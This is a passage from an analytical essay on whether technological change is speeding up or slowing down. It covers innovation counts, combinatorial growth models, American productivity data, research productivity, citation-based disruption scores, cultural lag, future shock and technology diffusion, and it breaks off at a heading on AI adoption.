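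He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit. He estimated that it had reached 85% of that limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He projected that the rate of innovation would fall below three innovations a year per billion people in 2024. Three a year was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

A low rate of innovation per person can still produce many innovations when the population is large. With about eight billion people, three per billion is 24 innovations a year. In the Dark Ages, when there were perhaps 300 million people, the same rate gave fewer than one a year. Huebner says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but too few to keep up with population growth. Since everyone can use the same invention, the total is a better guide to how fast life changes, while the number per person is closer to a measure of how hard it is to invent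 something. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) describes the trend as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That share could fall simply because population grew fastest in countries where few people had the chance to invent.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005) reports that Kurzweil dismissed the count because he considered the list arbitrary. His own milestones are open to the same objection. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and noted that some had improved exponentially and others had not.

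*Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports replies to Huebner from John Smart, who ran a foundation for studying accelerating change. Smart argued that much progress goes unseen, because a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but have very different technology under the bonnet. He also said that newer figures put American patents per head at 95% of their peak. By 2019 the patent office was granting roughly 500 patents a year per million Americans, well above the 1916 level. This undermines Huebner's second line of evidence, though patent law has changed so much that neither the fall nor the recovery is a reliable sign of inventiveness.

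Huebner's list of events is harder to dismiss. Such lists usually cover recent events in more detail, and this one has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. The same bias that may exaggerate acceleration in Kurzweil's chart should therefore have hidden a decline here. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's numbers correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, though Murray's inventories stop at 1950 and can't confirm anything later. Independent lists therefore agree that innovation per person declined, as well as that the gaps between milestones shrank. Both could be true because the population grew so much.

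### New things from old ones

A newer group of models is meant to explain acceleration, not only fit curves to it. They build on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise by combining things that already exist. Three elements can form 7 combinations, counting single elements, pairs and the triple. Ten elements can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million.

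Most combinations are useless, and larger ones are less likely to work. Bellina and colleagues assume that the chance of success falls by a constant factor α with each added element. If M is the number of elements so far, new ones then appear at a rate of approximately

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the pace. Each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + α, and the rate becomes infinite at a finite date. For Modis's milestones they estimate α at 0.67, so each milestone makes further ones arrive 67% faster.

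They fitted quite different versions of the model to five sets of data: the two milestone lists, world population since 1000, world output since 700, and American patents. For population they allow only pairs, because people reproduce in pairs, and this makes growth proportional to the square of population. That explanation is doubtful, because a woman in a city twice as large has about twice as many possible partners but doesn't have twice as many children.

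For patents, the elements are the patent office's technology codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, and the number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes. Patents therefore grew exponentially over time, with no singularity. Of the five, only the patent data count inventions directly, and they show a steady growth rate.

So the same idea can produce either exponential or faster growth, depending on which combinations the modeller allows and what counts as an element. Bellina and colleagues made these choices after seeing the shape of each series, so the good fits are only a weak test of the theory. They are cautious about predicting when growth would become infinite. The infinity appears only when they treat time as continuous, and a version with discrete time steps grows explosively but stays finite at every date. They also cite a remark in von Foerster's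 doomsday paper that Charlemagne would have predicted a population singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one 30 years ahead.

These models also leave out the work of trying combinations. Even 300 elements can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, so inventors can never test more than a tiny fraction. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in the 1990s that growth eventually depends on how many promising ideas people have the resources to develop, because the supply of untried combinations is practically endless. In that case, adding another element makes little difference, and the pace of invention depends on how many researchers there are and how much each can do.

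## Has the pace of change slowed since the mid-twentieth century?

Several economists have run thought experiments much like Urban's and concluded the opposite: that life in rich countries changed fastest between about 1870 and 1970, and has changed more slowly since. Productivity statistics and some studies of scientific research support this view. But the debate often mixes up three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that growth has slowed, that each improvement now takes more research, and that daily life changes less than it used to.

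### Old kitchens and outhouses

Paul Krugman, a Nobel-winning economist, uses the kitchen to judge whether change has slowed. *The Kitchen Test*, a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes Krugman's conclusion that the change in how Americans lived between 1918 and 1957 was "immensely greater" than the change since, although the later period was already longer. Cowen cooked in a 1950s kitchen and didn't feel at a disadvantage. He cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who found that only the dishwasher, the waste disposer and the microwave oven were revolutionary kitchen appliances in the previous eighty years.

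In *'Futurism' is in the past*, a review of the economist Robert Gordon's history of living standards, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Krugman extends the idea to whole homes. Someone from today who walked into a 1940 city apartment would find plumbing, a gas range, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone. They would miss television and the internet, but they could manage. City people of 1940 were horrified when they entered the 1870-style homes that survived in the rural South. Econlib quotes the economist Larry Summers saying much the same of his own family. His grandmother would have struggled to live in her girlhood home, while he would miss relatively little in his childhood home.

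These visitors all travel back in time, but the economist Scott Sumner, like Urban, sends people forwards in *The modern world*, on The Money Illusion. His grandmother was ten in 1900 and lived in a small Wisconsin town without running water, electric light, telephones or cars.

| Visitor | Brought to | Gap in years | Sumner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Roman of AD 200 | 1900 | 1,700 | Surprised by some gadgets, but not awestruck |
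| His grandmother in 1900 | 1960s | about 65 | Almost as stupefied as a Roman would be |
| Himself at ten, in the 1960s | 2011 | about 45 | Very impressed by the internet, but asks where his flying car is |

In Urban's terms, a DPU ended in the 1960s and the next one hadn't arrived by 2011. This fits Urban's main story, which treats 1750 to 2015 as one jump. Sumner admits that his view is highly subjective, and his last trip covers about twenty fewer years than the one before. A ten-year-old who travelled from 1966 to 2026 would meet machines that hold conversations, so the verdict might be different now.

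The direction of travel explains some of the disagreement. People who go back in time already understand what they find and mostly notice what is missing, while people who go forward have to make sense of things that didn't exist in their own time. Someone from 1940 might therefore be astonished by a video call today, even though someone from today could live in 1940 fairly comfortably. The rest comes from what the travellers look at. Urban's teenager in 1985 misses computers and phones, while Krugman's visitor to 1940 checks the taps and the stove. Urban and Krugman could both be right if, as Muehlhauser suggested in his reply to Urban, progress has sped up in information technology but not in most other areas.

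Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, asks his audiences to choose between two options. They can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing invented since. Or they can have everything up to Facebook and the iPad, but they must carry water in, carry waste out and use an outhouse. Audiences laugh because the first option is obviously better. Gordon says that in 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water.

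Gordon's choice shows that plumbing matters more than one decade of gadgets, but it doesn't show that change has slowed. Someone in 1925, in the middle of Gordon's century of rapid change, would probably also have given up everything invented since 1915, including radio broadcasts, to keep running water.

Some people have faced a similar choice in real life. On The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly disputes Gordon's conclusion and points to farmers in south-western China who have mobile phones but no toilets or running water. I would be careful with this example because a family can buy a phone on its own but usually needs the whole village to build pipes and sewers.

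### What would you rather buy?

Cowen has also proposed a test in which people choose between spending $1,000 on the goods of 2000 and spending it on the goods of 1900, at the prices of the time. The economist Bryan Caplan, who learned the test from him, writes on Econlib (2011) that most people would choose 2000. According to official figures, prices rose about twentyfold over that century, so $1,000 should have gone much further in 1900. Anyone who prefers 2000 must think that new and better goods more than made up for the higher prices.

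In Marginal Revolution's *My email to Don Boudreaux and David Henderson* (2008), Cowen imagines choosing between the 1900 Sears mail-order catalogue and a modern one. With $5 to spend, you might prefer the 1900 catalogue, which would at least get you a few good white shirts. With $10,000, you would prefer the modern one. Basic goods were cheap in 1900, but many modern goods weren't for sale at any price.

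People disagree more about 1973. On Econlib, Caplan quotes the economist Arnold Kling, who thinks many people would refuse 1973's median income plus 25% if they also had to accept 1973's goods and prices. Sumner would go back to 1973 "in a heartbeat" if he could take his 2011 income with him, because he could then buy a house in the Hollywood Hills. Kling's traveller would stay near the middle of the income distribution, but Sumner would be rich compared with his neighbours, which is part of what he would enjoy.

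Sumner's preferences are also weak evidence about whether progress slowed. At the same income in dollars, he would choose 1973 over 2011, and 2011 over 1900. Official prices rose about fivefold from 1900 to 1973 and again from 1973 to 2011. To him, new goods more than made up for the first price rise, which implies improvement of at least 2.3% a year, but not for the second, which implies at most 4.3% a year. Steady improvement of 3% a year fits both preferences. His choice of 1973 over 2011 partly reflects faster inflation after 1973, so it doesn't show that improvement slowed.

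Cowen replied to Caplan that life is still getting better, but more slowly than before. The spending test can't refute this, because it only shows whether life has improved. Kling, in *A thought experiment on living standards*, defends such tests by pointing out that official statistics are thought experiments too. Statisticians have to decide how much better a new car is than an old one before they can say how much car prices have risen.

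### Productivity since 1920

Economists usually look for a slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and that capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%. Capital then accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of 1.4%. Gordon's book gives these averages for the United States:

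| Period | TFP growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) rose by about 32% over the 44 years after 1970. It would have risen by about 128% at the rate of the previous half-century. Gordon attributes the faster growth before 1970 to electricity, the internal combustion engine, plumbing, chemicals and modern communication, and the brief recovery after 1994 to computers and the internet.

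Growth had also been slower before 1920. Gordon writes in the IMF's *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016) that output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, more than a percentage point faster than from 1890 to 1920. American productivity growth therefore seems to have accelerated and then slowed.

Output per hour is a broader measure than TFP, because it also rises when workers get more equipment. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, reports that American output per hour grew by only 0.97% a year from 2006 to 2016. The slowdown was even steeper in Western Europe, where growth fell from 4.76% a year in 1950–70 to 0.55% in 2006–16, though part of the early growth came from rebuilding after the war and catching up with American methods.

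American productivity growth has picked up somewhat since then. In businesses outside farming, output per hour grew by a little under 2% a year between late 2019 and mid-2025. That is well above the rate for the last decade Gordon covered, but still below the average for 1920–70.

### What output figures miss

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks these figures are a poor guide to technology. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he argues that statisticians designed GDP for "a wheat-and-steel economy" and that it misses much of the value of digital goods, better medical care and greater variety. In his example, a power company replaces a fossil-fuel plant that produces electricity at 15 cents a unit with a wind farm that produces it at 15.5 cents. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, although the wind farm does far less damage to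 the climate. He adds that earlier TFP growth was overstated because nobody subtracted the cost of the pollution.

Value missing from the official figures can explain a slowdown only if statisticians now miss more of it than they used to. Gordon points out that they never counted most of the benefit of refrigerators, antibiotics or free radio either. Measurement would also have had to get worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006 to produce the pattern in the data. He cites a survey in which most estimates of the value of free internet services account for less than 0.1 points of the slowdown after 2006. One estimate accounts for 0.6 points, but he thinks other measurement errors cancel about half of that.

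Mokyr replies that the share of the economy that is hard to measure has grown. Health care, for example, rose from 13.1% of American GDP in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. This shift would make official figures understate growth by more, but even if they understated improvements in health care by 5% a year, the four-point rise would add only 0.2 points to the overall error. TFP growth fell by much more, about 1.5 points, between 1920–70 and 2004–14.

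Other omissions make recent growth look too fast. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, note that unpaid work at home was worth about 37% of American GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017. As women moved into paid jobs, the statistics counted their new output but not the loss of the cooking and childcare they gave up. Including that work would lower average growth over the period by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

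Mokyr's better reply to Gordon's list of great inventions is that they arrived over a century, while smartphones spread in less than a decade, so comparing their total value doesn't tell us which period changed faster. Life expectancy measures only one part of life, but an important one, and we can compare it across periods without relying on prices. Its improvement slowed too. According to Gordon, life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second.

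### Did technologies stop improving?

The investor Peter Thiel says that innovation has continued in digital technology ("bits") but not in physical technology ("atoms"). Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress, was sceptical at first but came to agree that American progress had slowed. He compares 1975–2025, which brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones, with 1875–1925, which brought the telephone and radio as well as electric power, cars, aeroplanes, synthetic fertiliser, plastics and the germ theory of disease. He also notes that American energy use per person levelled off around 1970 after growing for more than a century.

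Some of his examples are weaker than others. He lists smallpox among the diseases that earlier generations eliminated, but its last natural case was in 1977, which falls in his later period. People use energy for light, heat and transport, so flat energy use may partly reflect better technology. An LED bulb, for example, gives as much light as an incandescent bulb while using a fraction of the electricity.

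José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, accepts that TFP and GDP growth have slowed but denies that progress slowed across all technologies in 1970. In 2016 he collected performance trends for many technologies and found no general slowdown. Batteries and solar panels have kept improving since then. He thinks the term "great stagnation" encourages people to look for a single cause, even though flying cars, cancer drugs and housing have quite different problems.

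Ricón and Gordon can both be right, because a technology's effect on the economy depends on its share of total spending. If a product that accounts for a tenth of spending improves by 10% a year, it adds about one percentage point to TFP growth. If it becomes so cheap that its share falls to a twentieth, the same improvement adds half a point. TFP growth can therefore fall even if every technology improves as fast as before.

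Ricón also admits that his charts show how quickly existing technologies improved, but not how often completely new ones appeared. Counting breakthroughs is much harder than tracking the price of a solar panel. Crawford's comparison is about new technologies, so Ricón's trends don't refute it.

### More research for each improvement

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much research it takes to keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate. They define research productivity as

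research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by scientists' wages. If spending and wages both rise fourfold, the number stays the same.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. Matt Clancy reports in his review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, that the two-year doublings continued while the research effort behind them grew nearly twentyfold. The following table rounds this to twentyfold over forty years and sets the starting values of the last two rows to 1.

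| | At the start | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Growth in transistors per chip | 41% a year | 41% a year |
| Growth per unit of effort | 41% | 2% |
| Transistors added per year | 1 | about 1 million |
| Transistors added per unit of effort | 1 | about 50,000 |

Research productivity fell by 95% when measured by the growth rate, but each unit of research added about 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Critics of Bloom and colleagues prefer to measure the amount gained. Clancy illustrates their point with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because the same gain was added to a larger yield each year, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to about 1%.

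The critics have a reasonable case for measuring progress in corn yields by absolute gains, since an extra bushel feeds the same number of people whatever the yield was before. For the economy as a whole, the growth rate is more useful, because economists want to explain a fall in percentage growth.

Another objection is that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses gets harder over time, for example, but cars replaced horses. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this with broader measures. They found that saving a year of life takes more and more medical research, even though medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy. Raising a company's sales or American TFP by a given percentage also takes more research than it used to. Clancy concludes that the pattern has few exceptions. He leaves open whether discoveries have become inherently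 harder to make or research institutions have become worse at making them.

Mokyr accepts that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but argues that science makes harder ones possible. In his Nobel lecture, quoted by Conversable Economist, he says that growth from saving, trade or better institutions eventually runs into diminishing returns, but growth from technology need not, because new knowledge also produces new tools for research. The laser, for example, helped physicists detect gravitational waves, and geologists and archaeologists use it to survey land. He worries more about whether institutions will respond in time to climate change and ageing populations.

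The ladders explain how progress can continue, but they don't show that it takes less research effort than before. Researchers were already using lasers and computers during the decades in which Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling. To keep Moore's law going, the chip industry had to double its research effort about every nine years. One industry can do this by hiring people from others, but the whole world can't do it indefinitely while population growth is slowing, unless machines take over much of the research.

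### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) looked for a slowdown in science itself, using about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive discovery makes earlier work less relevant, so later researchers cite the discovery without citing the work it built on. To score a paper, they sorted the later papers into three groups:

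score = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

One way to measure whether a paper has displaced earlier work is to check whether later papers that cite it also cite its sources. The score is (A − B) / (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its sources. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its sources, and −1 means that every later paper that cites it also cites its sources. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90%. Scores for patents also fell steeply.

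Missing data may explain much of this. In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues point out that if a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite its sources. B and C are then zero, and any such paper with at least one citation scores 1. These gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose every paper's true score is zero, but references are missing for 20% of old papers and 2% of new ones. The average falls from 0.20 to 0.02, a drop of 90%, even though science hasn't changed.

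Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears once they account for these papers. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains even after accounting for them. Until the two groups settle this, the score is weak evidence for a slowdown. Even a real fall in the average could mean only that scientists publish many more routine papers. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly stable.

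Clancy describes other evidence that doesn't use this score. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in science went to discoveries from the previous twenty years, compared with about half today. Scientists asked to compare pairs of prize-winning discoveries showed no clear preference for those made since the 1940s over earlier ones. There are far more scientists now, so this fits the finding that important discoveries take more work, but it doesn't show that fewer of them are happening.

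### Three slowdowns that don't coincide

The fall in the growth rate is the best supported of the three claims, but mainly for rich countries. Cowen and Southwood point out that measures per person often show a slowdown while world totals keep growing quickly. The totals keep growing quickly largely because China, India and other poorer countries have adopted technologies that already existed elsewhere.

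The rise in research effort is also well supported, but it can't by itself explain why growth slowed around 1970. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, which begin in the 1930s, research productivity was already falling during the decades of fastest growth, but rising effort made up for it. Something else must have changed, such as the number of researchers added each year, the kinds of things people bought or the supply of inventions as useful as electricity.

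Change in daily life is the hardest of the three to judge. Gordon argues that many of the great changes could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Americans went from three-quarters rural to four-fifths urban, and their homes went from freezing in winter and stifling in summer to about 22°C all year. These changes follow S-curves with natural ceilings, so they had to slow down however inventive people remained. Gordon is right about that, but we can't infer from it whether other parts of life, such as work, friendship or medicine, will change as much next.

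The thought experiments also describe mostly American lives. In rural China, most families got their first refrigerator after 2000. If those families applied Krugman's kitchen test, they would probably say that life had changed most in the past few decades, when his own kitchen hardly changed.

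## Do people and institutions adapt as fast as technology changes?

When rural Chinese families bought their first refrigerators after 2000, the home refrigerator was nearly ninety years old. An invention changes people's lives only once they have it. They may then need years to learn to use it well, and governments take even longer to write rules for it. Several writers argue that the pace of invention matters less than whether people can keep up. But measuring how fast people and institutions adapt has proved even harder than measuring how fast technology changes.

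### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay between a change in technology and society's adjustment to it "cultural lag". He separated material culture, such as machines and buildings, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and organisations that people use to live with it. Machines often change first, while laws and customs that suited the old machines remain for years.

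His most detailed case was industrial accidents. An injured American worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. This system may have suited small workshops, but it worked badly in factories full of powerful machines. Those machines spread from about 1870, but states began passing lasting workers' compensation laws only around 1910, a lag of about forty years.

Choosing the dates is the hard part of measuring how quickly institutions adapt. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, while Mississippi had no compensation law until 1948, although both could buy much the same machines. Politics explains much of the difference, and employers who avoided paying for injuries may have seen no need for change. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea of cultural lag stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics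 attacked it as subjective. The criticism was fair, since calling a law late assumes that it should have come sooner.

According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn also thought that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially, because a larger stock of them allows more new combinations (Kauffman's adjacent possible rests on the same idea). He therefore expected lags to pile up, perhaps until a revolution resolved many of them at once.

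Whether they pile up depends on two numbers. On average,

adjustments under way = new adjustments per year × years each one takes

People don't necessarily fall further behind when inventions arrive faster, because they may also adapt faster. If an invention that requires new laws and habits arrives every twenty years and takes forty years to absorb, a society is adapting to two at a time. If such inventions start arriving every ten years but take only twenty to absorb, it is still adapting to two.

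### Future shock and the life-change scale

Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, was more worried about individuals. In *Future Shock* (1970) he argued that too much change in too short a time makes people ill and confused, as culture shock can do to travellers. According to Swarajya's *The Brave New World*, he argued that people were moving into a "super-industrial society" whose pace leaves them stressed and disoriented. To show the pace, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent 650 of those lifetimes in caves and have had writing for only the last 70. He thought most of the goods in daily use in 1970 dated from the latest one.

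For medical evidence he turned to a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967. They asked 394 people to judge how much readjustment each of 43 events requires, compared with getting married. The death of a spouse scores 100, marriage 50, a change to a different line of work 36, moving house 20 and Christmas 12. The total of a person's scores over a year is supposed to predict illness.

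Rahe and his colleagues tested this on more than 2,500 American sailors, who reported their recent life changes before a voyage. The researchers checked the sailors' medical records afterwards. Toffler reported that the 10% of men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the least. Across all the sailors, however, the correlation between life change and illness was only 0.118, so life change accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed this kind of research in *Science* in 1976 and found that correlations were usually below 0.3, which corresponds to less than 9% of the variation.

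Even that weak link may have little to do with change. The list includes personal injury and illness, and people who were ill last year are more likely to be ill this year anyway. Later studies that separated welcome events from unwelcome ones mostly found that the unwelcome ones did the harm, but Toffler's argument depends on change itself being harmful, even when it is for the better.

None of the 43 events is a new technology, either. Technology can cause some of them, such as losing a job, and prevent others, such as the death of a child. A child's death scores 63, more than changing occupation and moving to a new town combined, which score 56. Families lost children far more often in 1800 than they do now, so average life-change scores may well have fallen as technology advanced. The scale does not support the idea that modern people are passing a biological limit on how much change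 they can bear.

### Yudkowsky's shock levels

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, proposed ranking people by the future technologies they can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 0 is comfortable with everyday technology. Level 1 adds things like virtual reality and living to a hundred, level 2 adds medical immortality and travel between planets, and level 3 adds nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI. Level 4 adds the Singularity and the end of life as we know it.

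Yudkowsky meant the scale as a practical guide for people explaining such ideas, and advised them not to go more than about one level above their listener. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* suggests that you can recognize your own level because lower ones seem boring and higher ones "look flaky".

Yudkowsky complained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that nearly everyone was soon using the levels to describe what fascinates them, when the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocks them. He joked that New Age believers rank at about level −3 by the original standard, because pyramids can still impress them.

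Unlike Urban's unit, the levels come in degrees, and a questionnaire could assign people to them. But they measure reactions to ideas, and a science fiction reader who is comfortable with the idea of galactic travel may still be unable to use everyday technology. The order of the levels may also be a poor guide to what people will accept in practice. Human-equivalent AI is two levels above virtual reality, but far more people now talk with AI systems than own a virtual-reality headset.

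### Teller's graph

The best-known picture of technology changing faster than people can adapt is a graph that Astro Teller, who runs Google's research lab X, sketched for the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Friedman printed a version in a 2016 book. A line for human adaptability rises slowly, and a curve for technology rises increasingly steeply and crosses it shortly before the present. WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* gives Teller's remedy as "learning faster and governing smarter", which would make the adaptability line steeper.

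Neither line is based on data. Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph*, whose author admits not having read the book, objects that the graph does not define technology, its rate of change, or adaptability. But Teller gave Friedman some rough figures in conversation that are specific enough to check. The last column below applies the formula for adjustments under way, taking a generation as 25 years and using the midpoint of each range.

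| Date | Time for the world to become uncomfortably different | Time to adapt | Adjustments under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand years ago | about 100 years | two or three generations | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 20–30 years | one generation | 1 |
| 2016 | 5–7 years | 10–15 years | 2 |

On these figures, the two lines crossed in about 1900, more than a century earlier than the graph shows. If people have been behind since then, they can evidently survive being behind. People can also adjust to two things at once, so nothing special happens when the lines cross. The number of adjustments people can handle at a time is what matters, and Teller offered no figure for it.

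Teller also thought that adaptation had sped up, with the time it takes falling from two or three generations to little more than a decade. Shortform's *1-Page Summary* of the book instead describes humanity as adapting "at a constant pace".

The meaning of the figures also shifts. In a passage that Service Science's *Book* quotes, Friedman asks how anyone can regulate a technology that "has come and gone in five to seven years" if it takes ten to fifteen years to understand it and pass laws. Five to seven years was Teller's estimate of how long a technology takes to transform the world, not how long it lasts. Friedman (2017), in *Thank You for Being Late*, a talk about the book, lists the iPhone, Android, the Kindle, GitHub and Airbnb among the breakthroughs of around 2007. All five are still in use almost twenty years later, so a government that needed fifteen years to write rules for them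 would have had time.

In the same talk, Friedman says that "social technologies" such as political reform and regulation froze after the 2008 financial crisis, just as physical technology took off. But society can adjust quickly when enough people want it to, and Friedman also marvels at how quickly ideas now change. He points out that Barack Obama went from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it within about five years.

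Observational Epidemiology's *Thomas Friedman blogging IV* (2016) makes what may be the best objection. It argues that technology is a set of tools, not, as Friedman treats it, one vast force to which people must submit. Good tools are easy to use, so adaptability doesn't have to rise in step with technology.

### How long inventions take to arrive

The evidence on how quickly technologies spread is much better. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

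For most countries nobody recorded when the first telephone or tractor came into use, so economists in this field estimate the date from the growth that followed. In simplified form, the model is

log of use = a + b × year + c × log(years since arrival)

Here *a* reflects how heavily a country uses the technology, while *b* and *c* set the shape of the curve. If *b* is 0 and *c* is 1, use grows at 20% a year five years after the technology arrives and at 5% a year after twenty. A country where telephone use is growing at 20% a year therefore probably got telephones about five years ago, regardless of how many it has now. The adoption lag is the time from invention to that estimated arrival.

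*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The last column below converts their estimates of how heavily developing countries use a technology, after allowing for income, into a percentage of the level in advanced economies.

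| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Use in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Across all 31 technologies, the adoption lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. Teller's guesses for how long the world takes to become uncomfortably different shrink at almost the same rate, halving every 56 years between 1900 and 2016. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Teller was describing how fast technology transforms the world, while an adoption lag covers only the time until a technology arrives.

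Part of the fall in adoption lags comes from the method. Each technology's average leaves out countries that haven't yet adopted it, which makes recent lags look short. The newest data end in 2023, so the longest possible lag for a technology from 2009 is 14 years, whereas some countries waited 180 years for steamships. This can hardly explain the whole decline, though. The estimates for mobile phones cover 71 countries, and nearly all of them had a lag of 19 years or less, while the average for the telephone was about 50 years.

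The measured lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but electric cars were on the streets in the 1890s. Counting from 1890 would raise its average lag from 37 years to 120. That delay came mostly from poor batteries and cheap petrol, so it is weak evidence of how fast drivers can adapt.

Fink and colleagues also report that lags have been falling much faster for inventions since 1990, by 5.7% a year. That estimate is based on only three inventions: the second, third and fourth generations of mobile network. Each could reuse the previous one's masts and customers, so their quick succession is weak evidence that unfamiliar technologies now arrive faster.

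### Arriving is only the start

A country can have a technology for decades while few of its people use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separated when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. According to an abstract of their work on Marginal Revolution, adoption lags in poor countries have converged with those in rich countries, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use the technologies they adopt has widened. They think the slow arrival of technology explains a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century.

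*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the spread between countries in the use of a typical technology is about five times as large as the spread in income per person. The gap in a given technology tended to narrow, by an average of 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. So countries can catch up in each technology as it ages and still start further behind in each new one.

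Fink and colleagues suggest that the widening may have reversed, because developing countries match or exceed advanced ones in the three recent generations of mobile network. But for these networks they count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who have no phone. Developing countries are at 43% for mobile phones themselves and 44% for the internet. The recent figures show that companies put up masts quickly, but can't be compared with the older ones.

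How heavily people use a technology matters more to daily life than when it first arrives. A village with one telephone at the post office has a short adoption lag, but its people still carry most of their news on foot.

### The fifty million users chart

A popular chart makes the speed-up look far more dramatic. It shows how long each technology took to reach 50 million users, typically 38 years for radio, 13 for television, 4 for the internet and, at the end, a few weeks for a mobile game. An early version appeared in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce. The report counted radio from when it first existed and the personal computer from the first kit, but the internet only from its opening to the general public. The internet took more than 25 years if counted from the first link of its ancestor, ARPANET, in 1969.

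Fifty million people are also a different share of the market for each product. They were nearly half of all Americans in 1920 and are about 0.6% of the world's population today. Suppose two products spread at the same rate, each starting with 0.1% of its market and doubling its share every year. The product in a market of 100 million people needs nine years to reach 50 million users, while the one in a market of 5 billion needs a little over three.

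The games and apps at the fast end of the chart are free and run on phones that people already own. A fairer comparison would measure from when people could first buy a telephone, a television or a smartphone, and would track the share of households that had one. By that measure, older technologies also seem to have spread quickly. Gizmodo reports that the share of American homes with a television rose from 8% in 1950 to 59% in 1954, and that the share with a refrigerator rose from 8% to 44% during the Depression years of the 1930s. The writer couldn't think of any consumer technology that had made a jump like television's between 2012 and 2016.

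These are also favourable cases, since television had existed for over twenty years before 1950. But they show that Americans could adopt an expensive, unfamiliar machine within a few years, long before smartphones.

### How quickly are people adopting AI?

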